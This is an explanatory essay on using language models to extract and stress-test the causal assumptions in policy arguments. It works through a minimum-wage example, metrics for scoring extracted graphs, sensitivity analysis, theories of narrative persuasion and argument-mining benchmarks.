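# Using language models to extract and stress-test the causal assumptions in policy arguments

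## What it means to turn a policy argument into a causal model

A policy argument supports an action by claiming it will bring about some result, but its author usually leaves out most of the steps in between. A causal model writes out those steps as claims about what influences what, so that a reader can examine them one by one. Drawing one by hand takes time. *The Young Adult Sleep model* (Uleman, Al-Shama and colleagues, 2026) relied on 14 experts and five rounds of questionnaires to produce a diagram of sleep and depression in young adults, with 29 variables and 175 connections. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a document and return a list of causes and effects almost at once. *Causal Claims in Economics* (Garg and Fetzer, 2026) used one to extract the claims of 44,852 economics working papers. How far to trust such output depends on whether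 the user wanted a diagram of only the author's own claims or of a good deal more.

### The argument as stated

Take the argument that raising the minimum wage will reduce poverty because low-paid workers will earn more. Logicians would call "poverty will fall" the conclusion and "low-paid workers will earn more" a premise, a claim offered in its support. Drawn as a causal graph, the argument has three nodes, which stand for quantities or events that can change, and two links, which are the arrows between them:

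minimum wage → (+) earnings of low-paid workers → (−) poverty

Every link runs from cause to effect, and in this model each also has a sign. A plus means that raising the cause makes the effect higher than it would otherwise have been, and a minus means that it makes the effect lower. With a minus link, poverty may still rise in a recession, but by less than it would have without a higher minimum wage. Multiplying the signs along a path gives the sign of the whole path. Here, a plus times a minus gives a minus, which matches the argument's conclusion that a higher minimum wage reduces poverty. Earnings are the mediator, the intermediate step through which the minimum wage is supposed to affect poverty.

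*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) defines an arrow from X to Y to mean that intervening on X may change Y while all else stays fixed, and uses notation to distinguish this from correlation. P(poverty | minimum wage = $17) is the distribution of poverty one would expect on learning that a state has a $17 minimum, while P(poverty | do(minimum wage = $17)) is the distribution one would get by setting the minimum at $17, whatever the state would have chosen for itself. The two can differ because a booming economy, for example, may both make legislators more willing to raise the minimum wage and lift families out of poverty. States with high minimums would then have fewer poor people even if the policy did nothing. The economy would be a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes one look like the cause of the other.

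Economists argue about this confounder. In *Minimum Wages and Poverty*, Burkhauser, McNichols and Sabia (2023) found no significant effect of the minimum wage on poverty. In their abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do higher minimum wages reduce poverty?* (2023), they describe earlier findings of large reductions in poverty as highly sensitive to the choice of macroeconomic controls, meaning the features of the economy that a researcher holds constant.

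The arrows that nobody drew matter as well. For a chain X → Y → Z, Ambuehl and colleagues show that the joint probability simplifies:

P(X, Y, Z) = P(Z | Y) · P(Y | X) · P(X)

Z depends on Y alone, so once we know Y, learning X gives us no further information about Z. Read as a causal model, the graph above therefore implies that the minimum wage affects poverty only through the earnings of low-paid workers, and not through prices, for instance. The author didn't claim this. *Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* (2026) points out that treating reported claims as links in one causal model adds assumptions that the sources never established. It therefore keeps a graph of claims separate from a causal model, though the first can help someone build the second.

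### What the argument needs

*How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, an interactive tool that the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) last updated in January 2024, gives a fuller account of the same policy. In this account, higher pay lifts some families above the poverty line, while other workers lose their jobs and some of their families fall below it. The tool also accounts for lower incomes for business owners and higher prices. CBO expects the effect of higher pay to generally be larger than the effect of job losses, so that poverty falls.

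Judged against that account, the one-sentence argument depends on at least three unstated assumptions: that workers keep their jobs and hours, that low-paid workers live in poor households, and that the state does not withdraw benefits as fast as wages rise. These assumptions do not all enter the graph in the same way.

To model the assumption about jobs and hours, we have to split "earnings" into hourly pay and time worked. Higher pay makes low-wage labour more expensive, so employers may buy less of it, and less work means lower earnings. The author needs the link from pay to jobs and hours to be weak. CBO reports that many studies find little or no effect on employment, while many others find substantial reductions. This link is a good candidate for a crux, which is a link where changing your mind would change your view of the conclusion.

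Benefits are similarly a side path that reduces the gain. *Minimum Wages and the Distribution of Family Incomes* (Dube, 2019) estimated that income gains at the bottom were on average 66 percent as large when tax credits and non-cash transfers were counted as income as when they were not. A British report, *The impacts of changes to the NMW, including NLW, on household incomes* (Bhattacharjee, da Silva Marioni and colleagues, 2026), also notes that taxes and benefits reduce the gain, though its simulations show only small reductions in the amount people work.

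The assumption that low-paid workers live in poor households is of a different sort. It concerns who lives with whom, and it determines whether raising low-paid workers' earnings does much to raise poor households' income. Cartwright, in *Will Your Policy Work?*, calls a condition like this a support factor and compares it to a pancake ingredient, since leaving out the flour gives you no pancake at all rather than three-quarters of one. Her example is class size. A randomised trial in Tennessee, which had the teachers and rooms it needed, showed that smaller classes improved results. California then cut class sizes across the state within months, but it had to find 18,400 extra teachers, hired many poorly qualified ones and ran short of rooms, and results generally failed to improve.

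Neumark and Wohl (2026), in *Do Minimum Wages Help Workers in Poor and Low-Income Families?*, cite a simulation in which poor families would have received 85 percent of the gains from a higher minimum wage in 1939 but 17 percent in 2003. The share fell largely because low-wage workers had increasingly become second or third earners in households that were not poor. A causal model of an argument that relied on the gains reaching poor families could have the same arrows in both years but support a much weaker conclusion in 2003.

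Adding the pieces, with prices as one more side route, gives a graph of eight nodes and ten links.

| Link | Sign | Standing in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage → hourly pay | + | Part of the stated claim |
| Hourly pay → earnings | + | Part of the stated claim |
| Earnings → real income of poor households | + | Implied by the stated claim; needs low-paid workers to live in poor households |
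| Real income of poor households → poverty | − | Implied by the stated claim |
| Hourly pay → jobs and hours | − | Unstated; the author needs it to be weak |
| Jobs and hours → earnings | + | Unstated |
| Earnings → benefits received | − | Unstated; the author needs it to be weak |
| Benefits received → real income of poor households | + | Unstated |
| Hourly pay → prices | + | Unstated; the author needs it to be weak |
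| Prices → real income of poor households | − | Unstated |

Multiplying the signs along each route shows that the one through pay, earnings and household income lowers poverty, while those through lost work, lost benefits and higher prices raise it. The signs alone don't determine the net effect, so the links also need sizes. A stress test can then vary those sizes to see whether the conclusion holds.

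### Graphs with and without feedback

No path in the table leads back to its starting point. Economists call such a graph a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, and the probability formula above depends on the absence of loops. But policy systems contain feedback. Suppose the law ties the minimum wage to consumer prices, one of the options in CBO's tool. A higher minimum wage then raises pay, higher pay raises prices, and higher prices raise the minimum wage again.

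A causal loop diagram can include such a circle. According to Uleman and colleagues, a loop with an odd number of negative links is balancing and tends toward equilibrium, and any other loop is reinforcing. The wage-price loop has no negative links, so it is reinforcing, even if its effect is weak in practice. If high poverty leads legislators to raise the minimum wage, and the increase reduces poverty, the loop has one negative link and is balancing.

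A DAG can represent the same feedback by giving each variable in the loop a separate node for each period, though this makes the graph larger. The minimum wage in 2029 affects prices in 2029, which affect the minimum wage in 2030, so no arrow points back in time. *Causal diagramming for assessing human system risk in spaceflight* defends the ban on cycles by arguing that real feedback happens in sequence, even when the interval is tiny, whereas two nodes with arrows pointing at each other would have to cause each other at the same instant.

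The right form for a policy argument depends on what one wants to see. Cartwright finds that loop diagrams show more of the steps, as well as side effects, but cannot easily show that several support factors are necessary together. California needed teachers and rooms at once, which a set of plus signs does not convey. It also matters whose beliefs a diagram contains. *Long drives and red tape*, a study of rural veterans' access to primary care, treats the arrows in a causal loop diagram as relationships its makers believe in, whether or not anyone has established them.

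### Reporting, supplying and judging

The minimum-wage graph can answer three separate questions, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

One task is to record what the author claims. The text alone determines the right answer, which for our argument is the graph with two links. Garg and Fetzer limit themselves to this task and do not judge whether the claims they extract are true. *Identifying attributions of causality in political text* (2025) does the same for a different reason. Politicians make causal claims to win support or deflect blame, so false claims are as worth recording as true ones. For Dube's paper, Garg and Fetzer's public database lists four links, all of which follow the abstract closely. Three run from higher minimum wages to family incomes or poverty, and the fourth records that reduced public assistance offsets part of the gain. None concerns jobs or hours, so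 the links don't show what the paper assumes about employment.

Supplying what the author must assume is harder, because the text doesn't state it. Arguments with an unstated premise, called enthymemes, are the norm. Hitchcock's *The Problem of Missing Premisses* reports samples in which the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6 percent of arguments from scholarly books and 7.7 percent of those from callers to radio talk shows. It also presents a classification by the philosopher Robert Ennis, in which some implicit assumptions back up a stated premise, some are presuppositions without which a premise would make no sense, and some, such as "workers keep their jobs and hours," fill the gap between premises and conclusion.

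But we could fill the gap with the assumption that nobody will lose a job, or with the weaker one that wage gains will outweigh the losses. The weaker assumption is more charitable to the author and closer to what the conclusion requires, because CBO expects job losses and still expects poverty to fall. Philosophers disagree about whether any unstated assumption is strictly necessary to an argument. *Necessary Assumptions* (1999) quotes Stephen Norris and Ennis advising readers not to ask for necessary assumptions, since there are none, and then defends criteria for finding them.

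Judging whether the claims are true takes evidence about the world, and the evidence on the minimum wage conflicts. Dube's estimates imply that a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage cuts the poverty rate among people below retirement age by roughly 2 to 5 percent in the long run. Burkhauser, McNichols and Sabia estimate that the same rise increases the probability of longer-run poverty by a statistically insignificant 0.17 percent. Neumark and Wohl used a large US survey that oversamples low-income families and found that higher minimum wages reduced the employment, hours and earnings of low-wage workers in poor families. If they are right, the argument fails at its first stated link. Someone persuaded by their findings can still agree that the two-link graph represents the argument correctly.

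Powell, Copestake and Remnant (2023), in *Causal mapping for evaluators*, observe that evaluators want to know both how things influence one another and how the people involved think they do. A language model makes it easy to mistake one for the other. It probably learned a good deal about minimum wages and jobs in training, so even when asked only to report the argument, it might add the link from pay to employment because economists often discuss it. The graph would then reflect more knowledge of the subject, but it would no longer represent the author's argument. Marking each link as stated, needed or added, much as the table does, at least lets readers see where this has happened.

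### Scoring an extracted graph

Researchers measure how well a model extracts a graph by comparing its output with a reference graph made by people. Suppose an analyst draws a graph of a longer memo that spells out all ten links in the table, and a model given the same memo returns five links. Four form the chain from the minimum wage through pay, earnings and household income to poverty. The fifth goes directly from the minimum wage to prices. Strict scoring counts this link as wrong because the analyst's graph connects the two only through hourly pay.

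- Precision is the share of extracted links that are right: 4/5 = 0.8.
- Recall is the share of right links that the model extracted: 4/10 = 0.4.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.53.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a good F1 by returning only a few links it is likely to get right. Here the model's precision is high, but it missed every link through jobs, benefits and prices. This is a serious failure because those links are where the argument is easiest to challenge.

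The choice of reference graph can affect a model's score more than the model's skill does. If the model saw only the original one-sentence argument and returned its two links exactly, it would have reported the argument perfectly. But it would score zero under strict comparison with the ten-link graph, which has no direct arrow from the minimum wage to earnings or from earnings to poverty. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem when they built a test from published causal loop diagrams for *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* A text supports many valid levels of detail, so they told each model how many nodes to draw.

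Kappa measures agreement between two coders after allowing for chance. Eight nodes make 56 possible directed links (8 × 7), and the analyst and the model each judged whether each link was present. Both said yes to 4 and no to 45, so they agreed on 49 of the 56, or 87.5 percent. Given how often each said yes, chance alone would produce agreement of about 76.4 percent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.875 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.47. A coder who drew no links would agree with the analyst on 46 of the 56 but have a kappa of 0, because chance alone would produce that much agreement.

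Saklad and colleagues report all four measures for a check on their own reference graphs. A second annotator relabelled 37 diagrams containing 879 links, and the comparison showed 22 missing links and 5 spurious ones. Precision was 0.994, recall 0.975, F1 0.984 and the reported kappa 0.987. However, the annotators were copying finished diagrams, whereas two people who start from prose have to choose the nodes and arrows themselves.

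## What a text leaves open, and how a causal model is stress-tested

Two careful readers can draw different causal graphs from the same policy argument without either misreading it. Ambuehl and colleagues discuss a study by Andre and colleagues (2024) that asked people to explain, in full sentences, why inflation had gone up. Two research assistants then turned each answer into a graph. When one assistant drew a link, the other drew it too 77 percent of the time, but their full graphs matched only 51 percent of the time. When one assistant's graph included an indirect effect, with one cause working through another, the other's graph matched only 21 percent of the time. Such low agreement is a problem for analyzing policy arguments, which consist largely of indirect effects. Better coders or better software might agree more often. But many answers may not correspond to any single graph, a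 question Ambuehl and colleagues leave open.

### Choices left to the analyst

Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguous variable names. The minimum-wage argument has the premise that low-paid workers will earn more, and "earn" could refer to hourly or annual pay. If an analyst reads it as hourly pay, the link from the minimum wage to earnings is close to true by law, and the dispute over lost jobs and hours concerns the link from earnings to poverty. If the analyst reads it as annual pay, that dispute concerns the link from the minimum wage to earnings. Both graphs have three nodes in the same order with the same signs, but someone looking for the weak point would pick a different link in each.

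Naming gets harder with many documents. In *Causality Elicitation from Large Language Models*, Kameyama, Kato and colleagues (2026) give three phrases that might come out of a discussion of trade policy: the reintroduction of tariffs on major partners, the maintenance or expansion of tariffs, and growing protectionism with more trade friction. They suggest that all three may describe one event, "tariff tightening." But friction could just as well be a consequence of tariffs, and then merging the phrases would delete a causal link. In one of their case studies, a language model wrote 100 analyses of how President Trump's deal-making might affect Japan, and software grouped the events they described. The researchers had capped the number of groups at 30, and the resulting graph had 30 nodes. They acknowledge this and describe the degree of merging as a policy for the analyst to choose.

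The level of detail is another choice, because one arrow can stand for several mechanisms. Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, use the example of a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados. One step in their diagram runs from retailers raising prices to consumers buying less. Some consumers might decide that the drink is no longer worth the price. But the government had presented the tax as a health measure, so the higher price might instead remind them that sugary drinks are bad for them. That works only if they care about their health, connect the price with the tax and remember the warnings. An official could promise that higher prices will cut consumption without choosing between these mechanisms, so an analyst who splits the arrow into smaller steps has to make that choice.

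Adding variables to a causal graph can even change what counts as a cause. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) discusses an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which a switch decides which of two inputs controls an output. Both inputs are on, and the switch selects the second. If the modeller adds a variable for each route, recording whether it carries the signal, the first input is not a cause of the output. With a different pair of added variables, both inputs and the switch count as causes. The paper also gives a useful rule that anyone who adds a variable must be able to imagine intervening on it. Hours of work meet this requirement in the minimum-wage graph, since an employer can cut hours without changing hourly pay.

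The analyst must also decide which factors to include in the model. Cartwright, Munro and Kelters find no clear line between a causal process and its background, and they suggest including what might plausibly change. By that test, the minimum-wage graph should include benefit rules that a legislature may soon rewrite, but it can leave out the existence of courts to enforce the wage.

The hardest choice is whether to include a link the text doesn't state, because leaving it out is also an assumption. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that an arrow in a directed acyclic graph only allows for an influence, while a missing arrow rules it out. The two-link minimum-wage graph, for example, left out prices and so ruled out any role for them.

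Asking the author to draw the graph may not settle what the text leaves open. In an experiment by Ambuehl and Huang (2025), which the same review describes, people spent 100 rounds with a system of three variables. They then stated what they expected from every possible intervention and drew a graph. Their stated expectations predicted their choices well, but their drawings predicted neither the choices nor the expectations. Asking about every intervention also has a drawback, because people may notice causal paths that they would otherwise have ignored. For example, an author may agree that job losses matter when a language model asks about them, without having assumed anything about jobs beforehand.

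### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

Many policy arguments rest on a success somewhere else, and these leave a good deal unstated. Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, a summary of their book on evidence-based policy, argue that a true fact about another place becomes evidence about this one only with further premises. A World Bank blog review of the book sets out the full argument in three steps:

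1. The policy played a positive causal role there, and the support factors it needed were present for at least some people.
2. The policy can play the same causal role here.
3. The support factors it needs here are present for at least some people.

A randomised trial can establish the first premise but not the other two. California's class-size programme failed on the third premise because there weren't enough teachers and rooms. *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) adds that the set of support factors must be complete.

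A nutrition programme in Bangladesh shows how the second premise can fail. In Tamil Nadu, in southern India, a programme gave poor mothers food, or money for it, and advice on feeding their children, and nutrition improved. The same approach achieved little in Bangladesh. Hardie and Cartwright's explanation is that mothers controlled the family's food in Tamil Nadu, while in Bangladesh mothers-in-law did, and they had not received the advice. The link from "help the mother" to "the child eats better" therefore held only in Tamil Nadu, though a link from "help whoever controls the food" might have held in both places.

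Hardie and Cartwright call moving to a more general description "vertical search" and looking for support factors "horizontal search". In *Evidence, External Validity and Explanatory Relevance*, Cartwright observes that more abstract causal principles generally hold more widely. They also give less guidance, because someone still has to find out who controls the food. Another reason she gives for the failure is that families often substituted the extra food for the child's usual share, which they gave to someone else.

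Even when a policy works the same way in two places, its overall effect can differ. Cartwright notes that a trial measures an average effect, and that the policy may help some groups and harm others. A place with a different mix of those groups can get the opposite result. She concludes that researchers value trials most when they don't know all the factors at work, and that in those cases they cannot check whether the same factors are present elsewhere.

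The World Bank reviewer complains that the book ignores tools that could help, such as experiments on a policy's mechanism and studies of how its effects vary between people. That is a fair objection to the book's practical advice but not to the premises, which such studies can support.

Hardie and Cartwright also recommend a premortem, which is imagining that the policy has failed and asking how. They don't claim that the method has a theoretical basis. It produces a list of suspect links, and a stress test can then show which would matter.

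### Running the tests

Some stress tests need only the graph and its signs, while others need numbers. Take an invented case in which a higher minimum wage affects 100,000 workers, each in a separate household. Thirty percent of the households are poor. A household's status can change in two ways:

| | Worker keeps the job | Worker loses the job |
|---|---|---|
| Poor household (30,000) | 25% leave poverty | Stays poor |
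| Non-poor household (70,000) | Stays out of poverty | 40% fall into poverty |

If j is the share of workers who lose their jobs, and it is the same for both groups, then:

households leaving poverty = 30,000 × (1 − j) × 0.25 = 7,500 − 7,500j

households entering poverty = 70,000 × j × 0.40 = 28,000j

net exits = 7,500 − 35,500j

Suppose that the best guess for j is 2 percent. Net exits are then 6,790, and the argument's conclusion holds.

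Removing the link from pay to jobs sets j to zero, and net exits rise to 7,500. At the best guess, job loss therefore reduces net exits by only 710. Removing the link from hourly pay to earnings has a much larger effect. In the ten-link graph, the policy would then act only through lost work, which benefits partly offset, and through higher prices. Poverty could not fall unless benefits more than made up for the lost pay, whatever the size of the remaining links.

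An analyst can test a link by **reversing its sign**. In textbook models where employers have power to set wages, a higher minimum wage can lead them to hire more people. The link from pay to jobs would then be positive, and the route through employment would reduce poverty. The link from hourly pay to earnings cannot be negative if hours are held fixed. But if the node is annual earnings, the link from the minimum wage could be negative, as Neumark and Wohl found for low-wage workers in poor families. So whether this test can reveal anything depends on how the analyst named the node.

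**Varying the rate of job loss** shows how high it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Net exits reach zero when j = 7,500 / 35,500, or about 21 percent, which is more than ten times the best guess. British civil servants call such a break-even point a switching value, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has a chapter on it.

One way to stress-test the model is to add a confounder. Suppose the 25 percent figure came from comparing states that raised their minimum wage with states that did not, and the first group had faster-growing economies. If growth accounted for 10 of the 25 percentage points, the policy would lift only 15 percent of the poor households whose worker keeps the job out of poverty. Net exits would be 4,500 − 32,500j, and the break-even rate would drop to about 14 percent. Growth could also have hidden some job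 losses, in which case the true j is higher than the estimate.

**Vary two links together.** Now suppose that only 10 percent of the workers live in poor households. Net exits become 2,500 − 38,500j, and the break-even rate is 6.5 percent. For any share s of workers in poor households, the break-even rate is:

j = 0.25s / (0.25s + 0.40(1 − s))

This gives 13.5 percent when s is 20 percent, and 38.5 percent when s is 50 percent. The formula can be plotted as a curve that separates the combinations of assumptions that support the conclusion from those that do not. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) develops statistical methods for such curves. The approach is to start from a conclusion and look for the weakest combinations of assumptions that still lead to it.

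Software for Bayesian networks, which attach probabilities to the nodes of a graph, can automate many of these calculations.

### Finding the crux

To rank the assumptions, the analyst needs a plausible range for each. The table below sets each assumption in turn to an invented worst case and keeps the others at their best guesses.

| Assumption | Best guess | Worst case | Net exits in the worst case |
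|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in poor households | 30% | 10% | 1,730 |
| Poor households lifted out if the worker keeps the job | 25% | 10% | 2,380 |
| Job loss rate | 2% | 10% | 3,950 |
| Non-poor households that fall into poverty after a job loss | 40% | 60% | 6,510 |

No single change reverses the conclusion, and job loss ranks only third. An analyst who stopped here would report that the argument has no crux.

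Testing the six possible pairs gives a different answer. With 10 percent job loss and 10 percent of workers in poor households, net exits are −1,350, so poverty rises. It also rises with 10 percent job loss and only 10 percent of the job-keeping poor lifted out, where net exits are −100. The conclusion holds for the other four pairs. Both reversals involve job loss, which looked fairly harmless when tested alone.

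The most common method of sensitivity analysis changes one factor at a time. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) says the crucial limitation of this method is that it misses the joint effects of factors. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) notes that official guidelines prescribe sensitivity analysis for impact assessments, but that no recognised syllabus covers it.

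Whether job loss is the crux therefore depends on what share of low-paid workers live in poor households. If the share is 30 percent and the other best guesses hold, two economists can disagree over whether job loss will be 2 or 10 percent without either having a reason to change their mind about poverty. If the share is 10 percent, the conclusion about poverty depends on which of them is right. Household composition is debated less than employment, but it can make a large difference, as the simulation that Neumark and Wohl cite suggests.

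Cartwright and colleagues offer a simpler rule, that a theory of change is no stronger than its weakest link. The rule is sound as an upper limit, since four independent steps that each have a 90 percent chance of working have only a 66 percent chance of all working. But it concerns how good the evidence for each link is, not how much the conclusion depends on that link. The conclusion may hold even if a poorly evidenced link turns out to be false, and a well-evidenced link, such as a side effect that everyone accepts, may overturn it.

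The ranking also depends on the ranges. If the worst case for job loss had been 25 percent, that alone would have reversed the conclusion. A language model that supplies both the graph and the ranges therefore strongly influences which link looks decisive, and readers need to know where each range came from. No test can examine a link that is missing from the graph, so a graph that omits employment will pass all of these tests no matter how many jobs the policy destroys.

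### How a causal model persuades

Two economic theories explain how a causal account can change minds without any new facts. Eliaz and Spiegler (2018), in *A Model of Competing Narratives*, treat a political narrative as a causal graph that people fit to accurate data. In their main example, the public hopes that a hostile foreign regime will fall and must choose between a hawkish policy of sanctions and a dovish one. In truth the policy makes no difference, and the regime falls half the time either way. Nationalism in the rival country is strong only when the policy was hawkish and the regime survived. Scaled to 1,000 past cases, the model's equilibrium looks like this:

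| Policy | Regime fell, nationalism weak | Regime survived, nationalism strong | Regime survived, nationalism weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | 293 | 293 | 0 |
| Dovish | 207 | 0 | 207 |

One narrative treats nationalism as a lever, meaning that sanctions affect the regime by changing nationalism. The regime fell in 500 of the 707 cases where nationalism was weak, or 71 percent, and never fell when nationalism was strong. Nationalism was always weak under dovish policy, so this causal graph implies a 71 percent chance that the regime falls under that policy. Under hawkish policy, nationalism was weak half the time, so the implied chance is 35 percent.

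The rival narrative treats nationalism as an outside condition that offers an opportunity: sanctions → regime ← nationalism. Nationalism was weak in 71 percent of cases, and under this graph's assumptions the policy did not affect it. When nationalism was weak, the regime fell every time under hawkish policy and half the time under dovish policy. The estimated chance of the regime falling is therefore 71 percent under hawkish policy and 35 percent under dovish policy. The two graphs use the same three variables and the same data but lead to opposite recommendations, and both are wrong.

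A reader could catch both errors by checking the missing arrows against the cases. The lever graph has no direct arrow from sanctions to the regime, which implies that policy makes no difference to whether the regime falls once nationalism is known. Yet among the cases with weak nationalism, the regime fell far more often under hawkish policy. The opportunity graph has no arrow between sanctions and nationalism, but nationalism was strong in half the hawkish cases and none of the dovish ones.

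Eliaz and Spiegler assume that the public does not make such checks. People look only at the correlations a narrative highlights, and they adopt the combination of narrative and policy that promises the best outcome, after allowing for how far the policy is from the one they would otherwise prefer. Eliaz and Spiegler reason that one citizen has little influence over policy and so loses little by being hopeful. Their model treats the public as a single representative person, which *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (2022) later replaced with a society of different groups.

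The assumption about hope has found little support in the laboratory. Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, had people choose between two advisers with conflicting causal models and let them consult charts of the data. Three fifths consistently rejected models that the data contradicted. Another fifth caught only the errors visible in simple correlations, and the rest made no consistent use of the data. Another treatment restricted access to the data and the models' structure. Among the people whose choices it was designed to reveal, two thirds chose cautiously, by looking at the worst case, and one third chose whichever option promised the most. Field evidence supports the theory better. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a study by Angrisani and colleagues in which the theory could account for how Americans' beliefs about Covid-19 precautions changed.

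In the other theory, people choose the account that fits best. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) describes an investor assessing an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially considers every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. In this example, one rate truly governs all five companies, so the forecast for the sixth should be (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 57 percent. The entrepreneur's advocate proposes that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three companies count, which raises the forecast to (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80 percent.

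The false account also fits the observed record better, so an investor who chooses by fit will adopt it. The record has a probability of 8.3 percent under the false account and 1.7 percent under the true one, because the false account has separate explanations for the failures and the successes.

Fit also limits what a persuader can achieve. In another of their examples, an investor believes that 20 percent of actively managed funds are good, and sees one that had high returns last year. By the investor's own reckoning, high returns had a 35 percent chance, and the fund now has a 43 percent chance of being good. If a broker claims that only good funds get high returns, the investor rejects this account because under it such returns had only a 20 percent chance. The most favourable account that fits well enough raises the chance that the fund is good to 57 percent. Competition between persuaders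 pushes them towards accounts that fit the past so closely that the data hardly change anyone's mind.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people cannot come up with their own accounts and that they choose the best-fitting account instead of averaging several. They also assume that people don't discount an account because its source has something to gain, or allow for the fact that it was composed after the fact. They report that their main results hold qualitatively when people are more sceptical of biased sources or do average. Their "models" are more general than causal graphs because each is a rule for how likely the data would be under different states of the world.

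Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory with advisers and investors who saw the same ten-year record of a company's successes and failures. Advisers gave accounts of when the chief executive had changed and how likely success was before and after. These accounts shifted investors' beliefs even when the advisers knew no more than the investors, and accounts that fit the record better shifted them further. Investors chose an adviser's account over the true process 49 percent of the time when shown both side by side. Telling investors about the advisers' incentives did not bring the average investor closer to the truth.

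A language model that draws the only graph a reader sees is in the adviser's position, even if nobody meant it to persuade. Researchers have measured such framing effects directly. Asking for a rival graph would at least give readers an alternative, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume readers cannot invent themselves. But the people in Ambuehl and Thysen's experiment could check each causal model against data. Policy memos seldom include data, so their readers can check a graph only against the text, and several conflicting graphs may fit the text equally well.

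## Benchmark tests of argument mining

Argument mining is the attempt to identify automatically which sentences in a text belong to an argument and what role each one plays. This step comes before anyone can check a causal graph against a policy memo. A model that misses an objection or mistakes background for a reason will draw the wrong graph, however much information it has about the subject. Researchers score argument mining software on benchmarks, which are collections of texts that people have already labelled.

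### From a paragraph to an argument graph

Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, divide argument mining into three tasks: separating argumentative passages from other text, sorting them into types such as claims and premises, and deciding whether one passage supports another, attacks it or has no bearing on it.

A short text about recycling shows the result. It comes from a set of 112 annotated texts, and Savingy and Yun (2025), in *AMELIA*, reproduce its annotation. In paraphrase:

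| Passage | Role | Link |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separating rubbish is a nuisance | Premise against | Attacks 5 |
| 2. Three smelly bags have to go into different bins | Premise against | Supports 1 |
| 3. Germany still produces too much rubbish | Premise for | Attacks the step from 1 to 5 |
| 4. Burning recyclable waste loses resources | Premise for | Joins 3 in that attack |
| 5. Berliners should become pioneers in waste separation | Claim | |

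All five passages belong to the argument, so filtering out non-argumentative text removes none of them. It would have removed a sentence such as "The city council meets on Tuesday."

The annotators treated passages 3 and 4 as an undercut, which accepts a premise but denies that the conclusion follows from it, although many readers would expect these passages to support the claim directly. The writer grants that separating rubbish is a nuisance but denies that this is reason enough not to do it. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, illustrate the idea with someone who sees a wet lawn and infers that it rained. Replying that the sprinkler ran overnight undercuts the inference, whereas replying that the lawn is dry attacks the premise.

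The lawn example also shows how "supports" differs from "causes". The wet lawn supports the conclusion that it rained, but the rain made the lawn wet, so the support link and the causal link run in opposite directions. People often reason from effect to cause in policy arguments, for example when they say that poverty must have risen because food banks are busier. Software that turned every support link into a causal link would list busier food banks as a cause of rising poverty.

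A causal graph of the recycling text might look like this:

waste separation → (−) burning of recyclables → (+) lost resources

waste separation → (+) smelly bags → (+) nuisance

Only the causal link from smelly bags to nuisance also appears in the argument graph. The graph represents the claim that burning recyclables loses resources as a single node, so it doesn't show the causal link within that claim. The main claim recommends an action, so the links to it from its supporting reasons are not causal.

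Attack relations between claims also do not correspond to negative causal links. In the minimum-wage argument, the link from earnings to poverty is negative because higher earnings reduce poverty, yet "low-paid workers will earn more" supports "poverty will fall". Argument mining can therefore identify which passages a causal graph should draw on and which of them are objections, but the causal links must be extracted separately.

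### Sorting sentences for and against

Pietroń and colleagues tested ten models, from small versions of Meta's Llama to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, without training any of them for the task. They used two collections, UKP and Args.me. UKP has about 25,000 sentences on eight controversial topics, including the minimum wage, and the sentences are labelled as for, against or no argument. Args.me has arguments from debate websites, all of them either for or against.

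GPT-5.2 matched the human label for 78.0 percent of UKP sentences and 91.9 percent of Args.me arguments. Args.me is easier in one respect, because it has two possible labels instead of three. On UKP, answering "no argument" every time would be correct about 56 percent of the time. Models have still improved a lot on UKP. Pietroń and colleagues report an F1 of 77 percent for GPT-5.2, compared with 58 for BERT, a small language model from 2018, and 43 for an older kind of neural network.

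Asking the same question in four different wordings and taking a vote raised accuracy on UKP by an average of 4.5 percentage points. With voting, the open model gpt-oss-120b reached 82.1 percent and overtook GPT-5.2, at 80.4 percent. Voting is an easy improvement, but its success also means that a model's answer often depends on the question's wording.

The most common error was to label a neutral sentence as an argument, partly because most UKP sentences are neutral. The direction of the error varied by topic. The three models that the researchers examined most closely tended to label neutral sentences about the death penalty as opposition and those about the minimum wage as support. The latter mistake accounted for 30.3 percent of their errors on the minimum wage. Pietroń and colleagues suspect that the models assign a stance according to what people usually say about a subject. An analyst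 using such a model might therefore be given arguments for the minimum wage that were not in the neutral briefing it processed.

Sentences built around "but" or "although", which are common in policy writing, caused the most errors, roughly 6,900. For example, one speaker claimed to strongly support the right to bear arms, but said that something must be done to keep guns out of the wrong hands. The model gave too much weight to the opening concession.

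Other errors came from taking facts too literally. For example, gpt-oss-120b labelled a sentence neutral when it implicitly criticised school uniforms by reporting a study in which students at schools without them had higher self-perception scores. In about 1,100 cases, models added context from the public debate that was not in the sentence. One model classified a sentence about cloning plants for better nutrition as not an argument because it did not address the ethics of cloning people or animals.

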